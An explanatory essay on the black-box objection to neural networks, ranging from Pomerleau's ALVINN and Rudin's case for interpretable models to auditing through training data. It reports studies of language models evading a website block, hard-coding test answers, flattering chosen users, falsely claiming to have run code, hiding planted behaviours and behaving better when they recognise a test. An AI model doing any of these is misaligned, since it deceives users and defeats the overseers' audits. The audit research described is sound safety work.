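# The Black-Box Objection to Deep Learning, and Whether AI Systems Can Be Audited Through Their Training Data

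## What does it mean to call a neural network a black box?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot see or understand. Critics apply the term to neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots, image classifiers and self-driving cars. Engineers supply examples rather than write the rules for turning inputs into outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples. Critics object that nobody can interpret those numbers, so nobody can properly oversee the program. One reply is that people can read and change the examples.

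### Pomerleau's driving network

A case from the early 1990s illustrates both the complaint and the reply. Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built a network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) that learned to steer a vehicle from a few minutes of human driving. In the popular version, told by Davide Castelvecchi in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), the vehicle suddenly swerved as it came to a bridge, and Pomerleau grabbed the wheel. He discovered only after long testing of the network's responses to images that it had been using the grassy roadside to judge the road's direction.

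Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), gave a different account of how the fault appeared. Understanding that account requires some knowledge of a network's parts, and ALVINN is small enough to describe completely.

A program shrinks each camera image to a grid of 30 by 32 points, which gives 960 brightness values. Each value goes to one input unit. Every input unit connects to each of four "hidden" units in the middle, and every hidden unit connects to each of 30 output units, which stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Each connection carries a number, its weight. A hidden unit multiplies every incoming value *x* by the weight *w* on its connection, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squashes the sum into the range from −1 to 1:

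h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉₆₀x₉₆₀ + b)

The output units do the same with the four hidden values, and the pattern of activity across the output units gives the steering direction. In the lecture slides *ALVINN*, Waibel counted 961 × 4 + 5 × 30 = 3,994 weights, including the constants.

Training sets those 3,994 numbers. Each camera frame is a training example, and the human driver's steering at that moment is its label, the answer the network should give. The network computes an output, and the program measures the error *E* between output and label. Back-propagation then calculates, for each weight, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and the program moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it: w ← w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The program then repeats the process with the next frame. No one specifies what a road is, and training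 can put weight on any feature of the images that correlates with the right answer.

On a divided highway, one network learned to steer by the grass along the left edge of the road. Pomerleau trained each network on less than two miles of road, and on this stretch grass was all that appeared along that edge. In the shrunken image it formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner, which grew larger as the van moved left and needed to steer further right. Training therefore put large weights on the upper corners and left the centre and bottom of the image largely unused. Pomerleau could see this in a diagram that shows each weight as a lighter or darker square at the position of its pixel. The steering error more than doubled on test images with a guardrail in place of the grass. On the highway, the network drove for about four miles, then swerved when it reached a bridge with concrete barriers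 along its edge.

Pomerleau corrected the network's reliance on grass by altering the training images. He first added random speckle to the whole picture, but this made the steering worse because it hid the lane markings and left the large patch of grass as the clearest feature. He then recoloured whole patches of the image or added new ones, mostly near the upper corners, three out of every four times an image was shown to the network. This worked because the grass was no longer a reliable guide to steering. The retrained network drove 21.2 miles on the same highway, including the bridge, before failing where the road's width changed. Pomerleau doubted that more driving data would have worked as well. Bridges are rare, so a network can lower its total error by following the grass nearly everywhere, even if this causes a few large mistakes.

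So the weights did reveal this fault, contrary to the popular story, but they did not reveal the faults in other networks. Pomerleau trained one network on a road without left turns and found that its weight diagram gave little sign of anything wrong. He then varied the position and angle of the road in the input images step by step. The tests showed that the network strongly suppressed the correct answer wherever the road called for a left turn. The cause was again something missing from the training images.

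### From ALVINN to language models

Deep learning means training networks with many layers of hidden units between input and output. Each unit does much the same arithmetic as a unit in ALVINN, but the networks are much larger. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has tens or hundreds of billions of weights, also called parameters.

Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes a huge body of text and learns to predict each next piece of it, so the text supplies its own labels. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one, using chosen examples of good answers and rewards for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Developers do this during post-training,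 and customers or researchers may do it again afterwards for their own purposes. Improvements in capability are increasingly concentrated in post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

"Training data" therefore includes web pages as well as the example answers, ratings, and recorded attempts at tasks that the later stages of training use to adjust the weights.

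### Secrecy, lack of expertise and opacity

People who call a system a black box may mean different things. In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third is machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates.

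Suppose a bank's model rejects someone's loan application. If the bank keeps the model secret, a court or regulator can order the bank to disclose it. If the bank publishes everything but the applicant cannot understand it, the applicant can hire an expert. But even an expert who can inspect every weight may be unable to explain why the model rejected the application. The word "opacity" is best reserved for this last problem, which neither disclosure nor expertise solves. Pomerleau's left-turn fault is an example, since he was an expert who had built the network and had full access to it.

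Philosophers often start from Paul Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, paraphrased it as a decision-maker's inability to survey, in time, the steps from a known input to a desirable output. On this reading, opacity is usually a practical matter of cost and deadlines, and it is not unique to AI, since human minds are often opaque to each other in the same way. Asking the system to explain itself may not remove the opacity. A later Crooked Timber post, *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), suggested that a running copy of a current model such as Opus 4.8 has no clear view of its own internal workings either.

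### Where the opacity comes from

Writers blame the opacity of deep networks on several properties, often all at once. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) tried to identify which of these properties are responsible, and first distinguished two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its weights. The two kinds correspond to two ways a doctor might defend a diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the scan or to earlier patients with the same symptoms.

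Søgaard takes a model that everyone agrees is transparent, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He starts with a small decision tree, which is a short chain of if-then questions, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each piece of evidence separately using frequencies counted from the data.

| Property of deep networks | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
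|---|---|---|
| Size: very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values vary smoothly instead of being either/or | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: outputs do not change in simple proportion to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality: hidden units have no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: training goes batch by batch, and the order affects the result | No | Yes |

A decision tree with four questions is easy to follow, but one with a million is too large for anyone to follow. Even in a huge Naive Bayes model, though, each number is still a simple statistic that a person could recompute from the data, so size does not hide where the numbers came from. People can cope with nonlinearity, as they do with tax systems that have thresholds. Søgaard compares hidden units without an assigned meaning to mass, which is shorthand for volume times density. Such combinations become hard to grasp only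 when they include too many variables, which is also a problem of size.

Incrementality makes even a network with just two weights training-opaque, because each weight reflects thousands of small adjustments whose order developers do not usually keep. Søgaard exempts incremental procedures that provably reach the same result in any order. But a network's training history does not affect how hard the finished network is to read, since a random draw could in principle produce exactly the same weights with no training.

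Søgaard also proposes a bolder hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits to having no proof that size is the only source of this opacity. ALVINN casts some doubt on the hypothesis. It had only four hidden units, yet Pomerleau found weights in one such network "puzzling", and the diagram failed to show the left-turn fault. If the hypothesis is right, a network of 3,994 weights is already too large to count as small. Modern networks remain far larger than that even after pruning. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 of every 20 weights with little loss of performance, but a model of a million weights would still have 50,000. A much simpler summary of the network is easier to read but less faithful to what the network computes.

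None of this makes networks worse than people. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows, and who may now be using eyebrows to diagnose the condition without knowing it. Her mistake would be the same kind as in the grass problem. Nobody can inspect every step of Mary's reasoning or recover every case that shaped it, whereas a network's computations are all explicit, and its developer could in principle keep a complete record of its training.

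### The objection and the reply

The black-box objection is nearly as old as practical neural networks. Pomerleau was already answering critics who held that a network may work but is of little use if nobody understands how or why. He disputed the "of little use" while agreeing that understanding matters where mistakes can be catastrophic. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Nobody can understand the inner working of a deep neural network.
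2. Nobody can monitor a system whose inner working nobody can understand.
3. Where the stakes are high, nobody should rely on a system that nobody can monitor.

It follows that nobody should rely on deep neural networks where the stakes are high. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The claim about high stakes is the most immediately appealing. In Castelvecchi's article, the Oxford computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi imagines a network that finds signs of future cancer in the mammogram of an apparently healthy woman. She would then have to consider surgery without knowing the risk factor.

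The argument depends more on the step from understanding to monitoring, and that step depends largely on what monitoring means. Here it means watching a system in use to notice faults and act on them. The International AI Safety Report (2025) treats monitoring after deployment this way, as one layer of protection that developers combine with safeguards in training and at deployment. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, uses a much stricter standard, the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities accurately, for any input, before they appear. He holds that advanced AI cannot meet it, and notes that one could argue for this from the impossibility of explaining such systems, though he also offers independent arguments. The safety driver in Pomerleau's van could not have met that standard, but noticed the swerve and took the wheel.

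The reply from training data can accept the first premise, that nobody can read the weights. The weights came from examples, and people can search those, count them, remove some and add others. Pomerleau repaired his network by changing the pictures and training it again, without directly editing any of its 3,994 parameters. Søgaard's training-opacity is a problem for this reply, because a person might read every example in a dataset and still not know what weights training will produce.

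Examining data also differs from monitoring. An audit is a structured examination of a system against a stated standard, carried out by the developer or an outsider. A data audit examines the training data, alone or together with the model. A defender of the objection can fairly say that such an audit does not monitor a system in use. Anyone answering the objection has to show that a data audit still provides some of what people wanted from monitoring, such as finding a fault before it does harm. Auditing ALVINN's data would have meant searching two miles of camera frames for anything that always accompanied the right answer, and an auditor who was not thinking about bridges might well have seen no problem with the grass.

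## Does opacity make a system impossible to monitor?

The black-box objection assumes that nobody can monitor a system whose inner workings nobody can understand. The safety driver in Pomerleau's van is a counterexample, since a driver can see the van swerve without understanding the system that steers it. Other mistakes are harder to see. When a judge keeps someone in prison on a model's advice, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released, so an observer may have no way to notice a mistake. The assumption is most plausible in cases like this, which are the ones that concern the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.

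### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of using black boxes and then trying to explain them. An interpretable model, in her sense, has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that lets people follow how it reaches its output. Researchers in the field commonly use "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model built afterwards to imitate the black box.

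Her main argument against these explanations is that if one matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. So any real simplification is wrong somewhere, and the user may not know where. Even an explanation that almost always gives the same outputs as the black box may misrepresent how it works, because two models can reach the same answers from different information.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's model could reproduce the scores fairly well and still misrepresent how COMPAS produced them.

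Saliency maps have a different weakness. They highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, but they don't show how the network used those parts. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog. One is supposed to show the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", but they look much the same.

A readable model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, independently, about 73% of COMPAS forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, whereas a judge who had the three rules in writing could see at once what they left out.

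*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal as a rule: where a decision deeply affects lives, nobody should use a black box unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Few black boxes would meet that standard, though how widely the rule applies depends on whether interpretable models are as accurate. For tables of data whose columns already mean something, Rudin reports little difference between methods. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and then correcting the data brought significant gains. She thinks designers can make image models somewhat interpretable too. But nobody has a model that can hold a conversation or write software and is simple enough to read as a short list of rules, so her proposal offers people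 who have to oversee a language model little beyond advice not to use it.

Rudin's argument also does not show that an opaque system is impossible to monitor. Some of COMPAS's faults come from its owner's secrecy, and disclosure would fix them. Researchers found that COMPAS was no more accurate than three rules by comparing its predictions with later arrests, which takes no knowledge of how it works. Rudin does establish that an after-the-fact explanation cannot certify a model, but such an explanation may still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

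### Treatments that nobody can explain

Medicine is the best-known counterexample to the claim that opacity makes a system impossible to monitor. The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors already rely on treatments whose mechanism nobody knows. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being able to say why it works, and doctors gave aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked. Evidence that patients get better justifies these prescriptions. *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper on AI and medical resources, attributes to London the view that accuracy backed by empirical evidence matters most in a medical AI system.

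London adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer returning, and only clinical trials showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. These people developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group, so the researchers stopped the trial early. Monitoring let them detect the harm and act on it without knowing why the supplements were harmful.

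Several replies to London concern what doctors owe their patients, and a hospital could accept them all and still monitor its black boxes well. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who cannot explain a decision provide less effective and less respectful care. He would reserve black boxes for patients in dire situations, or for uses where the doctor can confirm the answer independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. *“Just” accuracy?* holds that procedural fairness demands explanations when hospitals allocate scarce resources. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability by arguing that clinicians may prefer it to greater accuracy. If they do, a black box will help patients less than its test score suggests, because some doctors won't use it.

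The comparison with drugs is weaker in other respects. A developer may replace a language model within months, while lithium remains the same substance. Users also put models to purposes that nobody listed, whereas doctors prescribe lithium for a small number of conditions. Current models can often tell a test from real use, so they may behave differently in a trial, which lithium does not. London's argument works best for a fixed system with one narrow job and a measured outcome, such as a network that looks for eye disease in retinal images.

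### Opaque people

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because those critics overestimate how transparent people are. In a reply, *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill summarizes the argument as the claim that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

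Someone could agree that people are as opaque as machines and still hold machines to a higher standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations justify this. Scale is another reason, separate from their arguments, because every copy of a model has the same bias, whereas a judge's odd bias affects one courtroom.

Hospitals and courts supervise people whose brains nobody can read, using records, second opinions and appeals, so opacity alone does not make a system impossible to monitor. But this supervision works partly because supervisors are people themselves and can guess how another person will act in a new situation. Anyone who has watched a person drive well for four miles can be fairly confident that they will handle the next bridge. Pomerleau's network also drove well for about four miles, but it failed at a bridge because it had learned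 to steer by the grass beside the road.

### Evidence from outside the model

The philosopher of science Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is meant to represent, rather than the model's complexity. Her first example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, in which he placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved a coin whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated. Although anyone could follow the model, it could not explain segregation in real cities until researchers had some evidence that people's preferences about neighbours affect where they move.

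Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One sorts photographs of moles into healthy and cancerous. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the link is strong, and the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another network, Deep Patient, learned to predict 78 conditions from the records of over 700,000 patients, and nobody knows why many of its indicators are associated with disease. It had unexpected trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers guessed that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, a record of the test does little to distinguish between patients. This suggests that the network's predictions partly reflect doctors' decisions to order tests.

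One network was trained to guess sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five images of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, though many of the features it used reflected grooming and how people pose for dating profiles.

Sullivan's argument is about understanding diseases or cities through a model, and she accepts that a black box can keep people from understanding the model itself. Her argument therefore does not refute the premise about monitoring, but it shows how much people can learn about a model's reliability without reading its weights. For example, the developers trained the melanoma network mostly on pictures of white skin, and that alone is reason to distrust it on other skin.

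Sullivan also relies on saliency maps, which Rudin distrusts, but their positions on this point are closer than they seem. A saliency map can show that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, but not that a network responding to the right part of the picture is using it properly.

### How much access does an auditor need?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the values hidden units take for a given input) and the ability to fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about how developers built and deployed the system, including code, internal test results and the training data. An auditor can have white-box access without access to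 the training data.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe that goes through their five complaints about black-box access in turn.

| Complaint by Casper and colleagues | Reply by O'Neil |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors fall back on rules of thumb about which ones matter | Auditors can use all the historical data and see how the system treated actual people |
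| Auditors cannot study parts of the system separately | True, but an audit decides whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system can pass a discrimination test and still have biased reasoning | The reasoning does not matter if the system consistently passes, preferably on a whole battery of tests |
| Explanations based on queries alone are often unreliable | True, because explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
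| The findings give little help in fixing the fault | True, but fixing is an engineer's job, and an auditor who also did it would have a conflict of interest |

Much of this is a disagreement about the word "audit". O'Neil accepts three of the five complaints but assigns the work to somebody else. The dispute about inputs is more substantial, and who is right depends on the system. If an insurer has scored patients for years, an auditor can use its records to check whether the scores treated one group worse than another, without access to the weights. An unreleased language model has no such history. Even after release, records of past use are little help in predicting how it will handle requests nobody has made before, and where a single failure would be very harmful, it is unwise to wait for the records to accumulate.

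### The audit of Claude Opus 4.8

A developer has every kind of access to its own model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes how the company used this access. Anthropic started with a largely handwritten list of about 1,300 scenarios. Two other AI models each worked through the list, for about 2,600 investigations in total. In each one, the investigating model played the user, supplied or simulated tools, and could rewind the conversation to try something else, so a single investigation might contain dozens of conversations. A separate model then scored Opus 4.8 on several dozen measures, including deception, flattery and cooperation with fraud.

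Anthropic ran the same audit on earlier models for comparison. Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most measures, but it still occasionally gave substantial help with extreme requests, including simulated attempts to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic also monitored the model in use. Before release, automated checks covered most of the traffic from the company's own staff and tests, and found attempts to get around a block on certain websites in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs they covered. Nobody had to understand the model's weights to find these attempts. Staff also reviewed the model's behaviour during training.

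Opus 4.8 can often recognise a test, which weakens the evidence from the 2,600 investigations. Anthropic asked the model to rate how likely various transcripts were to be tests, and its ratings easily separated fully simulated sessions from real sessions by employees. It had more difficulty when the test ran on a real, isolated computer and began with a copy of an employee's session. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model could tell real deployment data from synthetic versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

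To see whether a model's recognition that it is being tested changes the results, Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations for prompts that mention testing and for matched prompts that do not, then subtracted some of the difference while the model was running. Across 200 scenarios, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested and behaved moderately worse, with more deception and more help for misuse. Subtracting unrelated differences usually had a smaller effect in the same direction, and the interference also made the model's output worse in general, so some of the change may come from that damage. It still seems likely that the test results make the model look slightly better behaved than it is.

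### What researchers can read inside a model

The experiment also shows that auditors can now examine some of what happens inside a network. Interpretability, the field that studies this, has given them several tools, each of which provides a partial view. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to break activations down into "features", many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Anthropic picked out features connected with cheating, deception, distress and similar topics, sampled transcripts from the later stages of training, and flagged those in which one of these features was unusually active. Staff read the most worrying transcripts.

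Anthropic also started from transcripts that already looked bad and searched for features active in them. In one transcript, Opus 4.8 described an image that was not there. Its written reasoning did not mention that the image was missing, but a feature for missing attachments was active while it wrote.

A newer tool translates a model's activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic used it on sampled training episodes and, in about 5% of them, found signs that the model was representing a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned. The company does not yet trust the tool to give precise rates.

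In those cases the researchers had chosen their topics in advance or already had a suspicious transcript. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well auditing tools work for someone who does not know what the problem is. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, with one correct guess counting as a success.

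With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write varied texts, not formatted as conversations, for the target to continue. Average success across the tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models.

Tools that read or alter activations did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but on models trained more robustly against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. This was partly because the investigator failed to follow up on good evidence. For example, one model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong clue, but the investigator kept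 asking general questions about puzzles and code.

One of the successes came from the training data. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. Chatting with it rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that use activations helped. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The users it wrote claimed to work at Anthropic, as the users in its training examples had, which gave the investigator a useful clue. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

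So far, access to the internals has helped less than the work of Casper and colleagues suggests. This may be partly because the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and newer ones are more capable. The figures could also be too optimistic, since narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than an accidental fault would.

Another method uses the weights without trying to read them. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, begin with a suspicion. The auditor collects blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, but lets only a small random fraction *p* of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up more easily under this handicap than a model that does not. If *e(p)* is the score for the behaviour after training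 with the fraction *p*, the measure is

R = e(p) / e(1)

where *e(1)* is the score when all the trainable weights can change. A value near 1 means that the handicap made little difference.

Five models were built to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers in that case. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, but limited fine-tuning distinguished each one from its control. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their underlying model, most clearly when 10–20% of the trainable weights could change.

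They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model with nothing planted in it. An earlier large search had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With *p* at 5%, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both lashing out and recommending hard drugs.

The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, which is a real advance on searching for the right prompt, but must already suspect the behaviour and have another model or behaviour for comparison. Kane and colleagues chose their seven AuditBench models partly for how clearly each showed the planted behaviour, and have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

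### A strong claim and a weak one

Opaque systems can be monitored, so "Nobody can monitor what nobody understands" is false if it means that no monitoring is possible. The beta-carotene researchers caught a harm they could not explain, and Anthropic, by checking its own traffic, caught misconduct by a model whose weights nobody can read in full.

It can also mean that monitoring cannot rule out behaviour in situations that nobody has tested or observed. This weaker claim holds, and simple arithmetic shows how common an unseen fault could be. Suppose a fault appears in any given session with probability *q*. The chance that *n* independent sessions all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 5% when *q* ≈ 3/n. So if 2,600 sessions passed without a fault, an auditor could be 95% confident only that it appears in fewer than about one session in 870, a rate that could still produce more than a thousand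 instances in a million sessions.

Even that bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Anthropic chose many of its scenarios because they were unusual, and Opus 4.8 can often tell a test from real use. Running more tests of the same sort would lower the bound for situations like those tested, but not for situations the tests leave out.

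The real justification for Rudin's preference for readable models is that anyone with the three-rule model can work out its answer for every possible defendant before a court uses it. Nobody can do this for a large network, and partial readings of its activations do not come close. How much that matters depends on what the network is used for. A clinic that uses a network only on retinal images and checks the results against later diagnoses has few untested situations to worry about, while a company that lets a language model act on its computers has too many to test.

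It therefore has to choose which ones to try. The tools work much better for an auditor with a good guess, and limited fine-tuning cannot start without one. For the model that praised Anthropic researchers, that guess came from an echo of its training data.

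## Why might training data be easier to audit than the network?

The best-developed argument for auditing training data comes from discrimination law. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) agrees with critics that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do by reading its code. It adds that this limit is mathematical as well as human, so the only way to find out is to run the algorithm. It still argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decisions than when a person does. The reason, according to *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), is that algorithms need far more specific instructions than people usually do, and an investigator can examine whatever somebody had to specify.

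Suppose a firm turns down a woman for a sales job and she sues. The manager says he was looking for good workers, which could mean almost anything. He may be lying, or he may not know why he chose as he did, and nobody can have him judge the same application afresh with a man's name on it. Researchers can run a similar test across many employers. In an experiment in Boston and Chicago, CVs with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical CVs with African-American-sounding names. This is good evidence that some of those employers discriminate, but a court generally needs a named defendant and a particular decision.

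### The trainer and the screener

"The algorithm" in a hiring or lending system is two programs, a screener and a trainer. The screener takes one applicant's details and returns a prediction, such as the chance that the applicant will repay a loan. The trainer takes records of past cases and produces the screener. In Pomerleau's van, the screener was the network that steered, and the trainer was the back-propagation program that set its weights.

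People have to make some choices before the training algorithm can run, and those choices can leave a record. They have to choose a measurable outcome to predict. A police department may want good officers, but if it chooses to predict arrests, it will favour recruits who are likely to make a lot of them. They also choose which candidate inputs to collect. An employer that looks up rankings of four-year colleges but ignores two-year colleges knows more about white applicants' education, because white students attend four-year colleges at higher rates. Finally, they choose the training sample. If a manager who feels threatened by competent women hires only those who interviewed badly, a model that learns from the firm's employees will underrate women. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the sample as part of a broader choice of training procedure, which also includes how much effort the firm puts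 into making accurate predictions.

After that, the data determine which inputs matter. If left-handed and right-handed officers have performed equally well, training will give handedness little or no weight, regardless of the programmer's views on left-handed people. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore call the trainer "in some sense the opposite of a black box". This description overstates the transparency of neural networks, which are training-opaque in Søgaard's sense, but an auditor doesn't need to predict the weights. An auditor who has the ingredients can change one of them, retrain the model and compare the decisions.

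The proposal therefore depends on firms keeping records, and Kleinberg and colleagues would require them to store every component, including the training data, and make it all available for examination and experiment. Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity* lists the choice of outcome, the candidate inputs and the training sample as the records that regulators could demand. An auditor also needs the finished screener to try test cases on it. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

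An outsider can also use these records to look for cheating. A dishonest programmer might bury a line in the code that lowers every woman's score. An auditor who trains a fresh model on the same data should get noticeably better predictions than the firm's, because the penalty makes the firm's model less accurate. The auditor can also run the firm's trainer on invented data in which black applicants are more productive than white ones, and check whether the resulting screener still prefers white applicants. The auditor should compare approval rates as well as accuracy, since two equally accurate models can reject different people.

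### A lender's table

An invented example shows what rerunning training can establish. A lender has a table of 2,000 past borrowers, half from group A and half from group B. The table lists each borrower's income (high or low), whether they had recently moved house, and whether they repaid. The lender keeps group membership in a separate file and does not use it in training.

| Past borrowers | Group A: repaid | Group B: repaid | Both groups |
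|---|---|---|---|
| High income, settled | 475 of 500 | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| High income, recently moved | 70 of 100 | 270 of 300 | 85% |
| Low income, settled | 264 of 300 | 176 of 200 | 88% |
| Low income, recently moved | 80 of 100 | 240 of 300 | 80% |

Training here is averaging. The model predicts an applicant's chance of repaying from the repayment rate among past borrowers with the same entries, and the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance is at least 90%. To keep the arithmetic short, the auditor applies each model to the same 2,000 people, though a real auditor would use people whose records weren't used in training.

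The lender's model approves only settled people with high incomes, who make up 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The auditor deletes the column on moving house and retrains the model. The new model gives all 1,100 people with high incomes the same prediction, 1,005/1,100 or 91.4%, so it approves them all. Finally, the auditor restores the column and adds group membership as an input.

| Inputs used in training | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Repayment among those approved |
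|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, recent move | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 95.0% |
| Income only | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 91.4% |
| Income, recent move, group | 50% | 50% | none | 93.5% |

With this table and this way of training, removing the column on moving house cuts the gap by 20 points. The auditor found this by counting approvals, and could do the same if the lender had trained a neural network, without reading its weights. But a network's weights also depend on their random starting values and on the order of the examples, so the auditor would have to train each version several times and check that the change in the gap is larger than the variation between runs.

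The rerun does not show that the lender meant any harm, but under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a lender may have to justify a practice that disadvantages one group more than others, whatever its intentions. Both sides can argue from specific figures. Using the column raises repayment among approved borrowers from 91.4% to 95.0%, but it also means refusing 400 people, 340 of whom repaid.

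We can see why the column does so much damage by looking at the model that has group membership as an input. Among people with high incomes, a recent move is a bad sign in group A. Only 70% of movers in that group repaid, compared with 90% in group B. A model without the group column averages the two rates and refuses everyone who has moved.

Kleinberg and colleagues report a real comparison of this kind, using data on 4,274 white and 469 black students from a national survey that followed American teenagers into college. They predicted which students would have a college grade average below 2.75, and simulated admitting half of all the students. They then compared the classes each model would admit if 14% of admitted students fell below that average. The admitted class was 7% black with a model that ignored race, 11% black when they first adjusted the data so that both groups had the same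 average scores, and 19% black when the model could use race. High school results predict college results differently for black and white students, and the race-blind model used a single relationship for both.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that American courts would be very uncomfortable with a college that used race in this way, but an auditor can train such a model purely as a diagnostic. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) argue that even a planner who cares about equity would not change the training procedure for that reason, and would use biased data as long as they contained some signal. On that view, an auditor can learn a lot about what a column does by deleting it, even though deletion is often a poor remedy.

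### When the rerun misleads

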